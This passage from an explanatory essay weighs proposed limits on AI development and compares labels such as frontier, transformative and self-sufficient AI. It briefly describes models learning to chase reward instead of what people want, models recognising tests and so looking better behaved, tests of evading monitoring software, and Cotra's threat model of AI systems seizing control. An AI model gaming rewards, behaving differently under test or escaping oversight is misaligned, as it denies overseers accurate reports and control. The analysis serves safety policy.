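A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences in score came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

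Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his view that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit would tempt developers to understate their models' abilities, whereas the usual worry is that they will inflate their benchmark scores.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. If a practice task rewards the wrong thing, the model can learn to pursue the reward instead of doing what people wanted. As evidence, IT之家 reports scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. This evidence is weak because the trend covers only four models, and Kaplan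 admits that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which may make their behaviour look better than it is.

These objections would be decisive against a limit based on perplexity alone, but both of OpenAI's articles call for other measurements as well. Kaplan's figures show that a limit would have to rely heavily on those other measurements. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and a limit needs an upper bound.

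Kaplan would combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade the software that monitors it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work within the companies to check the results, which addresses a gap in OpenAI's plan. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that the scores come from the company's private code and that outsiders can't verify them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki's proposal didn't specify which safety milestone would lift the limit or who would verify it. The later article proposes that the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor the models. The auditors would also have to be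 independent of the companies that let them in.

Neither company's measure separates breadth from level of ability. OpenAI's perplexity scores cover one kind of text, and Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned from other material. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* draws on many benchmarks but reports a single number, so a large gain in mathematics could look the same as a small gain in everything. This matters little for a speed limit, but nobody could use either measure to determine whether a system is general.

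### The rival labels

Most people will keep using labels for the most advanced systems, and "frontier AI" is one of several available. The term never goes out of date, but a system can lose it when more advanced ones appear, even if the system itself hasn't changed. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it is nowhere near the frontier.

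It is easy for a system to qualify as "general-purpose AI", so the term covers GPT-4 as well as anything that might later deserve the name AGI. It is a good label for breadth alone, provided people don't expect it to distinguish between the leading models.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra later defined it more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The term avoids arguments about intelligence, and a collection of narrow systems could qualify. However, Karnofsky's definition depends on what people do with a system. Suppose this year's AI would take twenty years to transform the economy, and next year's would take two. Next year's system would transform the economy first, although this year's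 could have done so eventually, so it isn't clear which is transformative.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay, he used it for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. The phrase itself conveys none of these details. Amodei still used it in his November 2026 essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and a reader who hasn't seen the earlier definition could take it to mean any impressive model.

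Toner would replace the term AGI with specific milestones, each tied to a consequence. Fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid progress, AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses, and consciousness in an AI should change how we treat it. The table compares one such milestone, self-sufficient AI, with the other candidates.

| Label | Separates the systems of 2026 | Keeps breadth and level apart | Outsiders can check it | Lasts as AI improves | Best use |
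|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, undefined | No | No | No | No | Naming the field's old goal |
| Frontier AI | Yes, the newest from the rest | No | Mostly | Yes, but the members change | Rules for new models |
| General-purpose AI | Not the leading models | Yes, it covers breadth only | Mostly | Yes | Basic duties for developers |
| Transformative AI | No, there is no clear case yet | No | Only after the event | Yes | Planning for social upheaval |
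| Powerful AI | Only with a definition | Only with a definition | Only with a definition | Only with a definition | Shorthand within one essay |
| Self-sufficient AI | No, none qualifies | No | Partly | Until AI reaches it | Forecasting loss of control |
| Perplexity | Yes, but only by pretraining | No | Not yet | Until models near the floor | Comparing one company's pretrained models |

The table leaves out the requirement about who decides whether a system qualifies, because a company can misuse any of these labels by applying it to its own products.

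In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes self-sufficient AI as a clearer target for forecasts than AGI. She defines this as a population of AI systems, along with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the systems would have to repair the power grid and their data centers. Later they would have to mine quartz, make new chips and find new sources of energy as the old ones ran out.

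Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population matters for the worst case because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. She also thinks the milestone exposes disagreements that "AGI" hides. She says people lose interest when they hear phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", and everyone interprets them differently. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, so the more concrete description reveals that they expect a very different future from Cotra's.

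The milestone also depends on deployment. An AI that could run power stations might not have the robots in place to take over from the people running them. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that they will disagrees with her about something important.

Self-sufficiency doesn't measure generality, because many specialised systems might achieve it together. Nobody could test it directly, either. Outsiders could only count the jobs people still do in mines, factories and power stations, and judge which of them AI could take over. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential. She also warns against waiting for a clear case before taking precautions, because AI systems might seize control while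 they still needed people for some physical work.
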